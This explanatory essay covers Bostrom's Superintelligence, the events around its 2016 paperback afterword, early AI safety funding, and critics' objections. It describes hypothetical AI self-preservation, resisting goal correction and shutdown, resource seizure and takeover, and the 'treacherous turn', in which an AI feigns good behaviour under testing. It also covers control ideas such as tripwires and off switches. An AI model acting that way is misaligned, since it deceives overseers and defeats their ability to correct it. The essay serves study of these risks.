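# Nick Bostrom's 2016 Afterword to Superintelligence

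## The book and what its 2016 afterword says

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* is a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about what could happen if machines surpassed humans in general intelligence, and how people might prepare. Oxford University Press published it in 2014, when Bostrom was a professor at Oxford and director of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute he founded there and led until it closed in 2024. Bostrom argues that advanced AI could be an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's future potential. The book did much to establish AI safety, which is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including more capable future ones. Even *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024), a sceptical retrospective in Quillette, credits it more than any other book with moving such worries from "silly"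 to "serious".

Bostrom wrote an afterword for the 2016 paperback of *Superintelligence*. It follows the book's fifteen chapters and is at most four pages long, starting on page 321, with the endnotes starting on page 325. In its Indian catalogue entry for the paperback, Oxford University Press advertised "a new afterword on recent developments in the field" and listed nothing else as new.

The hardback came out on 3 July 2014, according to the Oxford Martin School's page for the book (*Superintelligence*, 2014). The paperback's release date varied by market. The press's Australian branch, which lists the book under its subtitle, gives 29 March 2016 (Bostrom, *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, 2016). The British bookseller NHBS gives April 2016 (Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, 2016), and the Indian date is 14 July. In June, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that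 works on the same problems, announced in its newsletter that the paperback was out "with a newly added afterword" and passed on Bill Gates's recommendation of the book (MIRI, 2016).

The Australian contents list stops at chapter 15, but this probably isn't evidence that the edition lacks the afterword. Both catalogues include chapter titles that seem to come from a draft, such as "Nut-Cutting Time" for the chapter printed as "Crunch time".

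### The argument of the book

Bostrom starts from the possibility of machines as capable as people and concludes that we need a way to control much more capable ones. He is less certain of this argument than his reputation suggests. "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong," he writes, in a line readers have copied to Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*.

The argument of *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) starts with human-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The book opens with a growth curve as a reason to expect one. The economist Robin Hanson had estimated how long the world economy took to double in each era: 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. The move to farming cut the doubling time by a factor of about 246, and the move to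 industry cut it by a factor of about 144. Another cut of either size would reduce it to between nine and sixteen days, which fits Bostrom's figure of about two weeks. But he places little weight on this, and says the case for taking machine intelligence seriously does not need it.

Bostrom relies instead on evidence from evolution. He argues that because a blind process has already produced human-level intelligence at least once, programmers working with foresight should be able to do the same far more efficiently. This argument supports the possibility of human-level AI better than it supports any particular date. Bostrom estimates that simulating every neural operation in the history of life would take between 10^31 and 10^44 computer operations, a range too wide to help much with forecasting. Besides AI, chapter 2 covers other routes to superintelligence: whole brain emulation (scanning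 a brain and running it as software), biological enhancement of people, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. If unaided researchers couldn't build a thinking machine, cognitively enhanced ones might still manage it.

People have been predicting human-level machine intelligence since the 1940s, and Bostrom concedes that the expected arrival date has receded at a rate of one year per year. He notes that two decades is a convenient distance for a forecaster because it is close enough to attract attention and about as long as the rest of a career. He thinks the pioneers underestimated the difficulty. Early programs relied on something like exhaustive search. In a deduction system with one rule and five axioms, finding a five-line proof means checking 5^5 = 3,125 combinations, which is easy. A fifty-line proof means checking 5^50, or about 8.9 × 10^34, which no computer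 can do. Better methods had to exploit the structure of a problem. By the 1990s neural networks, which learn from examples, had revived some of the optimism, but this history doesn't establish how much difficulty remains.

Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed specialists about what they expected. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025) reprints the letter they sent to the hundred most cited people in the field. They asked four multiple-choice questions, promised anonymity and said that the answers would go into the forthcoming book. They also warned that the results would reflect researchers' views only if nearly everybody replied, and they urged people who thought the exercise futile or misguided, the group most likely to throw such a letter away, to answer anyway.

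If machines reach human level, Bostrom sees no reason for them to stop there. He compares progress to a train that is likely to go straight through "Humanville Station", and he expects it to lead to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The reasoning goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine better than any person at all intellectual activities would therefore be better at designing machines, and its successors would be better still. The result would be an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise from roughly human-level to far greater machine intelligence.

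How rapid? Bostrom treats the rate of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists being improved. The rate of improvement is the first divided by the second. While people do all the work, optimization power grows slowly. Once the system does most of the work on itself, optimization power grows with the system's own intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and if recalcitrance falls, it grows faster still. If recalcitrance rises as quickly as intelligence does, because the easy improvements have run out, intelligence grows at a constant rate and there is no explosion. The outcome therefore depends heavily on recalcitrance, which nobody had measured. Bostrom's reasons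 for expecting a high ceiling on machine intelligence are firmer, because they rest on hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor of the time ran at about two billion cycles a second, seven orders of magnitude faster. An emulated brain running ten thousand times faster than a biological one could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

The speed of an intelligence explosion matters because it determines how far ahead the first superintelligence would be. If going from human level to superintelligence takes a week and the second-best project is six months behind, the leader will finish before its rival reaches human level. If it takes ten years, a six-month lead hardly matters, and several projects advance more or less together. Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world, and he thinks a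 fast explosion could well give the front-runner one. He also devotes a long chapter to the alternative, in which many machine intelligences compete.

Human powers with such an advantage have often held back from using it. Bostrom attributes this to people and states being cautious about resources. Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a state will not normally risk all its territory for a ten per cent chance of a tenfold expansion. An AI whose goals set no limit on the value of more resources has no such reason for caution, so it might accept a gamble for control of the world that a government would refuse.

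Whether it would want control depends on its goals, and here Bostrom combines two theses. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. This thesis is about intelligence and makes no claim about rationality or reason, which is how Bostrom answers the many readers who want to object that a truly rational being would see that some goals are worthless or wicked. A philosopher may hold that perfect reason leads to morality and still accept that a machine could be extremely good at planning without having that kind of reason.

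The second is instrumental convergence. An agent's final goal is what it wants for its own sake, and almost any final goal gives it similar reasons to want certain other things as means. Bostrom lists five (pages 132 to 137): continued existence, an unchanged final goal, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. For example, a machine whose only aim is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics when Bostrom wrote, would benefit from more computing hardware, and the Earth contains a lot of matter that could become hardware. Bostrom suggests that even if the machine didn't hate anybody, people might die of "habitat destruction", much as other species do when humans build.

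*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a seminar handout from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reduces this part of the book to a short deduction. Its premises are that a superintelligence has the means to control all resources, that its intelligence does not fix its goals, and that it will probably seek resources whatever its goals are. The conclusion is that it is likely to take over, resulting in human extinction. The reconstruction is useful because it shows how much the conclusion depends on each premise. But it is a little stronger than it needs to be, because it equates existential catastrophe with extinction, whereas Bostrom's concept also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose the chance of anything better.

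The remaining step is the control problem, which is how to control what a superintelligence would do. Bostrom divides the possible methods into two groups. Capability control limits what the system can do. Its makers might confine it, give it incentives to cooperate, keep it deliberately weak, or install tripwires that shut it down when it misbehaves. Motivation selection shapes the system's goals. According to KIT's handout, Bostrom thinks capability control is unreliable against a superintelligence, because such a system would probably see ways of acting on the world that its makers had missed. That leaves motivation selection, but goals are hard to specify. In one of the passages on Goodreads, Bostrom imagines a machine told to maximise pleasure filling the universe with digital minds reduced to their reward circuitry. They have no memory, perception or language, because those faculties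 use computing power and the instruction did not call for them.

Engineers normally test a system and fix what goes wrong. Bostrom doubts that this would work for a superintelligence, because of what he calls the treacherous turn (page 142). A weak system with bad goals, if it understood its position, would have good reason to behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Safe and dangerous systems would therefore both behave well in the laboratory. By the time the difference showed, the dangerous system would have the power to resist correction and, by instrumental convergence, a motive to do so. This is why Bostrom wants the problem solved before anyone builds a superintelligence.

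The argument is a series of steps that may happen, and all of them together are less likely than any one alone. If each of the first four has an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it, the probability that all four hold is about 41 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is about 6 per cent. Bostrom's position does not require a high probability. He writes in chapter 1 that the prospect would deserve the utmost seriousness even if people knew its probability to be "moderately small". The reason is the size of the stakes. On his estimate, the reachable universe could support 10^85 computer operations, and emulating a hundred-year life takes around 10^27. That leaves room for roughly 10^58 lives, provided there are no alien civilisations. A reader who does not count the absence of possible future people as a loss will find that figure much less persuasive, but the danger to people already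 alive remains.

### From the last chapter to the afterword

In chapter 14 Bostrom proposes a principle of differential technological development, which is to slow down technologies that raise existential risk and speed up those that lower it. Applied to superintelligence, it seems to recommend delay. But in a section headed "Second-guessing" (pages 293 and 294), he also gives an argument for starting now, which KIT's handout lays out in numbered lines. The argument is that society will prepare seriously only once broad parts of it take superintelligence seriously, and that will happen only when a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts early takes longer to succeed, because the technology it builds on is less advanced. Starting now would therefore give society more years to prepare, and more preparation is better. The argument is a good example of why strategy in this area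 is hard to get right. Its weak point is the claim about what it takes to get society's attention. If a book or a public warning could do that, nobody would need to start building superintelligence to get people to prepare for it.

In Chapter 15, Bostrom discusses how researchers should use their time. He argues that a discovery makes some information available earlier, and that its value is the value of having that information sooner. A mathematician who solves a problem that others would soon have solved has usually done the world little good. By that standard, researchers should prefer questions whose answers people need before a superintelligence exists. He then calls for work on strategy, for "good capacity" and for some particular measures. In the final section, "Will the best in human nature please stand up", he writes that, facing an intelligence explosion, "we humans are like small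 children playing with a bomb". There are many children, each with a trigger, and he thinks the chance that all of them will put the bomb down is almost negligible.

The afterword comes directly after this. Its text was not available for this account, which covers only its form, probable date and advertised subject. The contents list shows it as a single piece with no subheadings, unlike every chapter before it. The publisher says it covers "recent developments in the field", which could mean AI as a whole or the much smaller study of its risks.

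Bostrom had probably finished the afterword by about 2 February 2016, the date of the typesetting stamp in the paperback's page files, though late corrections are possible. The paperback was on sale in Australia eight weeks later. That gave him about nineteen months of developments after the hardback to choose from, including the Puerto Rico conference organised by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, and the open letter and research grants that came out of it.

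## From hardcover to paperback: events from 2014 to early 2016

The hardback of *Superintelligence* sold well for a dense work of philosophy, ranking seventeenth on The New York Times's list of best-selling science books for August 2014. Elon Musk promoted it on Twitter at the start of that month, before its American release, and wrote that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates recommended it in March 2015. He told an audience in China that he could not understand how people missed the size of the challenge, according to *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015). Sam Altman, who had recently taken over the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, called the book "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk, according to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025).

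None of the three did AI research. Many AI researchers thought Bostrom's fears were implausible, so praise from businessmen was unlikely to get universities and laboratories to work on the subject.

### The Puerto Rico conference

FLI, which the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014, tried to involve AI researchers by inviting them to meet the people who were worried about AI. The meeting ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both Skype and FLI, paid for it. According to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people took part.

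The attendees were a senior group. All three founders of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought a year earlier, attended and served on the organising committee. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, were also on the committee. Bostrom brought several FHI colleagues, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Google's general counsel attended, as did Ilya Sutskever, then an AI researcher at Google.

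The LessWrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI* noted afterwards that FLI had kept the meeting secret until it was over. FLI admitted no journalists and applied the Chatham House rule, promising not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission. Many speakers later released their slides, but the discussions stayed private, so outsiders can learn very little about how other attendees responded to the talks.

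The programme, which FLI published in *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), had four themes: the economy, the route to human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. The organisers asked the speakers on human-level AI to leave questions about machines' goals for a later session. This was sensible because a researcher can have a view on when such machines will arrive without having one on whether they would be dangerous. The session on Bostrom's subject, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", took place on the Sunday afternoon. He spoke alongside Musk, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman, and the panel included Yudkowsky and DeepMind's Shane Legg. Its questions included whether people could contain a superintelligent system and whether "friendly AI" was feasible. The legal session dealt with nearer-term problems. The organisers wrote that makers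 of self-driving cars could expect 16,000 lawsuits, and no thanks, if their cars halved America's 32,000 annual road deaths.

The participants agreed on what to study. FLI lists three results: an open letter, a document setting out research priorities, and a $10 million donation from Musk. It lists no joint finding on how likely an intelligence explosion is or when one might happen.

### The open letter

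By 11 January more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research group that had helped with the conference.

The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), begins by arguing that once an AI technique leaves the laboratory and starts to earn money, even small improvements are worth large sums, which attracts more investment and produces more improvements. AI's effect on society will therefore probably grow, and the signatories recommended more research on making it "robust and beneficial". "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do," they wrote. They mentioned the end of disease and poverty as a possible benefit. They referred to the dangers only as "potential pitfalls", and the letter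 does not contain the words "risk" or "superintelligence".

FLI attached a longer agenda, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), as a set of examples. In the call for proposals that followed, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), it grouped the computer science into four problems:

- Verification means proving that a system has the formal properties its designers specified.
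- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its specification doesn't also do things nobody wanted.
- Security means stopping outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping meaningful human control after the system starts to operate.

A system can pass verification but fail on validity, as Bostrom's pleasure-maximising machine does when it follows its instruction perfectly. The agenda also went further than the letter on the most capable systems. In the abstract of their grant application, which FLI reproduces in *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, MIRI's researchers cited the agenda's call for work on systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks.

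The letter's mildness made it easy to sign. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known researchers in deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), all signed, although FLI names none of them in the conference's group photograph. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, also signed, though he dismissed the fear of machine intelligence as a "Frankenstein complex". The AI Magazine version of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) carried an editor's note reporting nearly 7,000 signatures, and FLI had counted over 8,600 by the end of the year. These numbers are good evidence that researchers supported the proposed work, but weak evidence that anyone accepted Bostrom's argument.

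News coverage was more dramatic. Gizmodo called the document a "letter of warning", although its reporter quoted the text accurately and had signed the document. The Christian Science Monitor's headline on Musk's donation was *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015). In July the Oxford Martin School, FHI's parent body, posted a news story headed *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. In Kumar's (2015) press release, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Tegmark objected that the *Terminator* scenario distracted people from the real issues.

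The headlines misdescribed the letter but were closer to the views of its organisers. FLI wrote in its call for proposals that creating human-level or superhuman AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last.

### From pledge to grants

CSER (2015) reported Musk's pledge on 15 January, ten days after the conference. Musk explained that he agreed with leading AI researchers who were saying AI safety was important.

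FLI offered about $6 million in a first round of grants. Projects could get roughly $100,000 to $500,000 over up to three years, and a research centre could get up to $1.5 million. FLI expected to spend about half the money on computer science. It wanted to fund work that nobody else would, and told applicants that projects suited to its grants would generally be poor candidates for funding from the usual American government agencies.

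Nearly 300 applicants asked for $105 million. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had sent a representative to Puerto Rico, reviewed the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and now head of the AI company Anthropic. It concluded that Musk's $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded, and added $1,186,000. One difficulty was that FLI had to spend Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, and most applicants wanted equal yearly payments. If a one-year project took $100,000 of the first year's money, $100,000 would go unspent in each of the next two years. Open Philanthropy's money had no such restriction, so it could pay for the shorter projects.

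FLI announced 37 awards on 1 July 2015. It has reported the total as $7.1 million, "about $7 million" and $6.5 million in different places, but the individual awards in its annual report add up to $6.70 million. It kept another $4 million of Musk's pledge for later.

Some of the projects directly took up problems from Bostrom's book. MIRI received $250,000 for work that included research on "corrigible" agents, which do not resist when their programmers try to correct their goals. Most agents would have a reason to resist because of instrumental convergence. The team proposed to study this problem in toy models, and compared its approach to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out the rocket equation in 1903, long before anyone could build a rocket for space.

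Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 to study how a machine could learn what people value by watching what they choose. Existing algorithms assumed that people choose optimally. Such an algorithm would therefore infer that someone who keeps putting off a tax return does not much mind the fine. Evans wanted algorithms that allow for procrastination and impulse, and also asked whether a machine could learn all human values in this way.

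Paul Christiano, a graduate student at Berkeley, received $50,000 for an approach between full human control and no human control. The system would do what a human operator would have decided if asked. Christiano named two difficulties in his summary, which FLI published in *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The system might predict the operator's decision wrongly, and the operator might not understand the question well enough to give a useful answer.

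Open Philanthropy was pleased with the winners but had reservations about the process. Finalists heard that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why deep learning was under-represented. Some winners did not expect current methods to matter much in the long run. For example, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who received $119,670 to model which safety research to fund first, wrote that superintelligent systems would probably not use the architectures of 2015.

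The largest award was $1.5 million to Bostrom, more than a fifth of the total and over four times the next largest. It funded a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre to develop policies for governments and companies on the long-term effects of AI (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*). The University of Oxford said in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) that the grant would make FHI the largest institute in the world working on smarter-than-human AI. The paperback's title page lists Bostrom as director of the new Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre.

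### New organisations and the size of the field

Two larger organisations followed in December 2015. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, gave £10 million to set up the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015), Cambridge would house the centre and run it with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. The grant was worth about $15 million at the time, more than Musk's whole pledge to FLI. The same month, Musk and Altman helped launch OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, and Sutskever left Google to lead its research. *Timeline of AI safety* lists OpenAI's founding among the signs that the subject was becoming mainstream. Unlike the other newcomers, OpenAI meant to build advanced AI as well as study its risks.

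The best estimates of the field's size come from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). In 2014 FHI and MIRI did almost all the work and together spent $1.75 million. Total spending reached about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, when more than fifty organisations had AI safety programmes. Much of that count consists of FLI's grantees, and a professor with a three-year grant of $100,000 operates on a much smaller scale than an institute.

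At the end of 2016, MIRI had seven research fellows, DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain probably had about one each. That is between eleven and fourteen people at four of the main technical groups. There is no comparable headcount for 2014. By 2025 the field had about 1,100 full-time workers, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025).

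Most of the growth in spending came after Bostrom finished the afterword. FLI paid out about $2.6 million in grants during 2015, but universities spend grants slowly, and AI Impacts assumed that the grantees spent none of the money that year and 37 per cent of their awards in 2016. On that assumption, the grants account for over $2 million of the 2016 total and most of that year's increase. The growth in 2015 came mainly from MIRI and the first safety researchers in industry.

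### How much of this did the book cause?

The best argument for the book's influence rests on Musk. He praised it in August 2014, spoke in the same session as Bostrom five months later, and then paid for most of the grants. If the book led him to donate, its effect was very large, because his gift was, according to Ough, the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. But Musk gave the researchers' letter as his reason. By January 2015 he was also an adviser to CSER, so he had other ways of encountering these ideas.

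Open Philanthropy is an easier case because its staff wrote down their reasons. They already knew the arguments and wanted to find out why mainstream computer scientists had not engaged with them. Open Philanthropy paused its investigation when it heard about the Puerto Rico conference, but it kept up with major new material, including the book and some replies to it. Its staff attended the conference, and in March 2015 it named AI risk a priority. The conference seems to have influenced Open Philanthropy more than the book did.

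Some of the computer scientists at the conference had already considered the subject before Bostrom's book came out. Legg had written a doctoral thesis on theoretical models of superintelligent machines, according to his biography in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015). Selman and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, another of the organisers, had led a panel on AI's long-term future for the field's main American association in 2008 and 2009.

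Deep learning makes it harder to compare the periods before and after the book's publication, because it helps to explain both why the book was written and why it found an audience. Ough writes that FHI turned towards AI in the early 2010s as machine learning advanced. Bostrom was then planning a book on catastrophic risks in general, but the chapter on AI grew into the book's main subject. Khatchadourian suggests that the book may have drawn a strong response because AI had recently made striking advances. Google bought DeepMind six months before the book came out, and the signatories of the open letter cited progress in speech recognition and image classification.

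It is even harder to separate the book from the earlier work of FHI and MIRI. Bostrom had been writing about existential risk since 2001 and founded FHI in 2005. Khatchadourian describes *Superintelligence* as an attempt to bring philosophical rigour to a messy body of existing ideas, many of which had circulated in online groups. Several researchers from the two institutes also moved to DeepMind and OpenAI. Because the companies paid more, these moves raised recorded spending a good deal, but they may have added less to the amount of research.

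Nobody can measure how much the book contributed to these events, because there is no history without it for comparison. DeepMind would probably have hired safety researchers anyway, given what its founders already believed. It is much less certain that Musk would have given his $10 million, and without that money FLI could not have run a grant programme of anything like this size in 2015.

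## Early criticism of the book and Bostrom's replies

Early critics of *Superintelligence* accepted more of it than the headlines suggested. They mostly disagreed with Bostrom about when and how fast the danger would come, and how hard it would be to prevent. Bostrom's replies come from the book and interviews, and other writers answered some of the critics for him. The afterword may or may not repeat these replies.

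### Is superintelligence too far off to worry about?

Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave this objection its best-known form in early 2015. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* gives his reasons. Ng thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms from the existing ones. He said that systems for translating between English and Chinese had been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know how to work on that productively now.

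That last point is the best part of the comparison. Nobody knows enough about Martian cities to plan for crowding in them, and the crowding would build up slowly enough for residents to respond. Ng was still using the comparison in March 2016, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, who had spoken of a "Frankenstein complex", made a more careful case to Khatchadourian. He said that no responsible person expected anything remotely like real AI within five to ten years, though most computer scientists saw no reason it couldn't exist in a million years. He accepted that the field would one day face deep philosophical questions and that he could be wrong about the timing, but he wanted to see evidence.

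Bostrom's evidence on timing was the survey he ran with Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013. Bostrom and Müller asked four groups for the years by which human-level machine intelligence would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. The median answers were:

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
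| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Combined | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Even the most cited authors expected human-level machines far sooner than Ng did. But the survey is weaker than the table makes it look. People at the conferences on artificial general intelligence, who wanted the field to return to that goal, supplied 42 per cent of the replies and made the combined dates earlier. The medians also leave out everyone who answered "never", as 28 of the 170 did for the 90 per cent question. If we count those answers as later than any date, the median falls at about the 60th percentile of the dated answers.

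Sceptics may also have been less likely to answer the survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part because he thought the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. Bostrom and Müller then pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether sceptics were underrepresented. They also report a 2006 poll at Dartmouth College in which 81 per cent of 123 people thought that machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. That is a harder test than doing most jobs, but the difference between the two surveys' results suggests that the answer depends a lot on whom you ask.

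Bostrom thought the survey put too little probability on late dates, and writes in the book that a 10 per cent chance of no human-level machine by 2075, or even by 2100, "seems too low". So his reply to Ng relies on how long the control problem will take to solve, not on an early date for AI. He worried that solving it would take longer than building the AI. If it took 25 years of work from 2015, the solution would arrive in 2040, and on the survey's combined median there would be an even chance that it came too late.

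I think this answers the claim that the danger is too distant. To justify waiting, Ng would have to be nearly certain that human-level AI was centuries away, and his translation example shows only that the methods of 2015 were inadequate. Better methods can arrive suddenly. Stuart Russell reminded Khatchadourian that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. One well-chosen case doesn't show that breakthroughs are usually sudden, but it is a reason not to rely on an expert who is confident that none is coming.

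Bostrom has a weaker answer to Ng's doubt that productive work was possible. FLI's grantees had found problems to study, but nobody in early 2016 could tell whether results from toy models would apply to a real superintelligence. Long timelines did not reassure everyone, though. Geoffrey Hinton expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070, but he still told Khatchadourian that less intelligent things had no good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

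### Power and ethics

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote the most detailed early critique, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis 2014). He called the book's first three chapters the best survey of their material he had seen and directed his criticism at the rest.

One of Davis's objections is that greater intelligence need not bring matching power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small change in the brain gave humans enormous power over the world, but Davis replies that much larger increases in brain size earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to us as we do to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it compared to us as an elephant does to a mouse. He is also unimpressed by speed, because a machine that runs a tenth as fast as another can still do everything the faster one can, given ten times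 as long.

The fullest reply came from MIRI, in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015). MIRI objected that Bostrom never calls intelligence infinite or a superintelligence omnipotent, and that he offers his equations only as illustrations. On speed, it imagined a group of AI scientists who were no better than human ones but thought a million times faster. They would do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and 2,700 years of it in a day, which could decide any contest with people.

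This answers Davis's point about speed, but it doesn't show that power would grow in proportion to the speed of thought. MIRI concedes that a scientist who needs a particle accelerator still has to wait for somebody to build it. If a project requires nine years of thought and one year of experiments, thinking a million times faster cuts the nine years to about five minutes, but the experiments still take a year, so the project is only ten times faster. A tenfold advantage in all of science would be formidable, but people would have much more time to notice it and react than they would with a millionfold advantage.

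Davis's other main complaint is that Bostrom makes ethics look too hard. Bostrom assumes that researchers will solve computer vision and everything else that intelligence needs, but treats human morality as a special obstacle. Yet his superintelligence is supposed to be a master manipulator, and a manipulator has to understand what people consider right and wrong. If a machine can understand morality, Davis sees no obvious technical difficulty in getting it to behave morally. He suggests choosing some admirable people who are dead, so that the AI can't manipulate their opinions. The AI would read their biographies and be told to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

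MIRI answers that a machine could understand human morality without adopting it, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. Bostrom made the same point to Fitch in *Letter from Utopia*, in an interview after the paperback came out. He said that "empathy" can mean either knowing what other people feel or caring about it, and that psychopaths are often good at knowing what others feel without caring.

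The distinction shows that understanding does not guarantee obedience. It may not defeat Davis's proposal, though, because he wants to give the machine a rule to follow as well as an education. MIRI replies that if programmers write the rule before the AI is intelligent, they have to define a person's preferences in code, which nobody knows how to do. If they wait until it can understand the rule in English, they need it to be trustworthy already. This is a real difficulty, but Bostrom's preferred approach faces it too. He would have the AI work out what we would want if we were wiser and had thought about it for much longer, which also requires a machine that understands us very well and does as we ask.

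The two men disagree more deeply about whose morality the machine should follow. Bostrom wants to leave room for improvement on present-day ethics. Davis would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even 1700, than with one that worked out morality for itself, since it might conclude that humanity deserved extermination. MIRI's reply doesn't address this. A rule based on the morality of dead people would protect us from that conclusion, but it would also preserve whatever moral mistakes they made.

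Davis also recommends an off switch that the machine can't reach, wired if necessary to a small grenade. Bostrom's objection in the book is the treacherous turn, in which the machine would give nobody a reason to press the switch until it was too late. The switch could still be useful, because not every faulty machine would hide its faults. Bostrom told Fitch that such controls could be extra precautions but that nobody should rely on them.

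### Rapid takeover and fixed goals

Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Arizona State University, reviewed the book sympathetically in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). He thought the book had refuted the case for ignoring the subject, but wrote that it "hardly settles the issue" of whether one AI project could quickly pull ahead of all the others and take over the world.

Bostrom also drew on several other sceptics. Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate mental tools, so there is no single place where one project could improve it far faster than everyone else. Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress much faster. This matters for Bostrom's equation, in which an AI speeds up its own progress by adding to the effort. Yoshua Bengio thought that AI progress might stall because the complexity of problems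 grows exponentially. If each further step in ability took twice as much computing power as the one before, a millionfold increase in computing power would yield only about twenty steps.

Bostrom had allowed for some of this in the book, saying that a slow transition "cannot be excluded". His case for a fast transition rests partly on how similar human brains are. He told Khatchadourian that the brains of a village idiot and a scientific genius are almost identical, so researchers might struggle for decades to match the idiot and then surpass the genius before anyone raised the alarm. Davis had already objected that although Einstein's brain may differ only slightly from an ordinary one, we know less about what made him exceptional than about the abilities everyone shares, so the last small step could be slow.

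The experts' views were closer to Brundage's than to Bostrom's. The median respondent in the survey gave a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level machines and 75 per cent within thirty. Among the most cited authors, the figures were 5 and 50 per cent. In the book, Bostrom assigns a higher probability to a quick transition. His arguments show that one is possible but not that it is likely, so Brundage's objection stands. A slower transition would give people more chances to correct mistakes, but it would still be dangerous because they would have to work out how to control the machines.

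Ben Goertzel agreed with Bostrom, where Brundage had doubted him, that superintelligence would probably follow within years of human-level AI. Goertzel was trying to build human-level AI himself and expected it within one or two decades. His *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015) objects to Bostrom's picture of a mind. Bostrom treats an AI as a reward-maximiser, a system that pursues a given goal as effectively as it can. Goertzel prefers an account by David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, in which intelligence organises itself and develops through constant exchange with a changing environment. On that account, a mind would be unlikely to keep a foolish goal, such as making paperclips, while everything else about it developed. Goertzel also complains that Bostrom's arguments show only that a terrible outcome is possible, yet people then discuss it as though it were likely.

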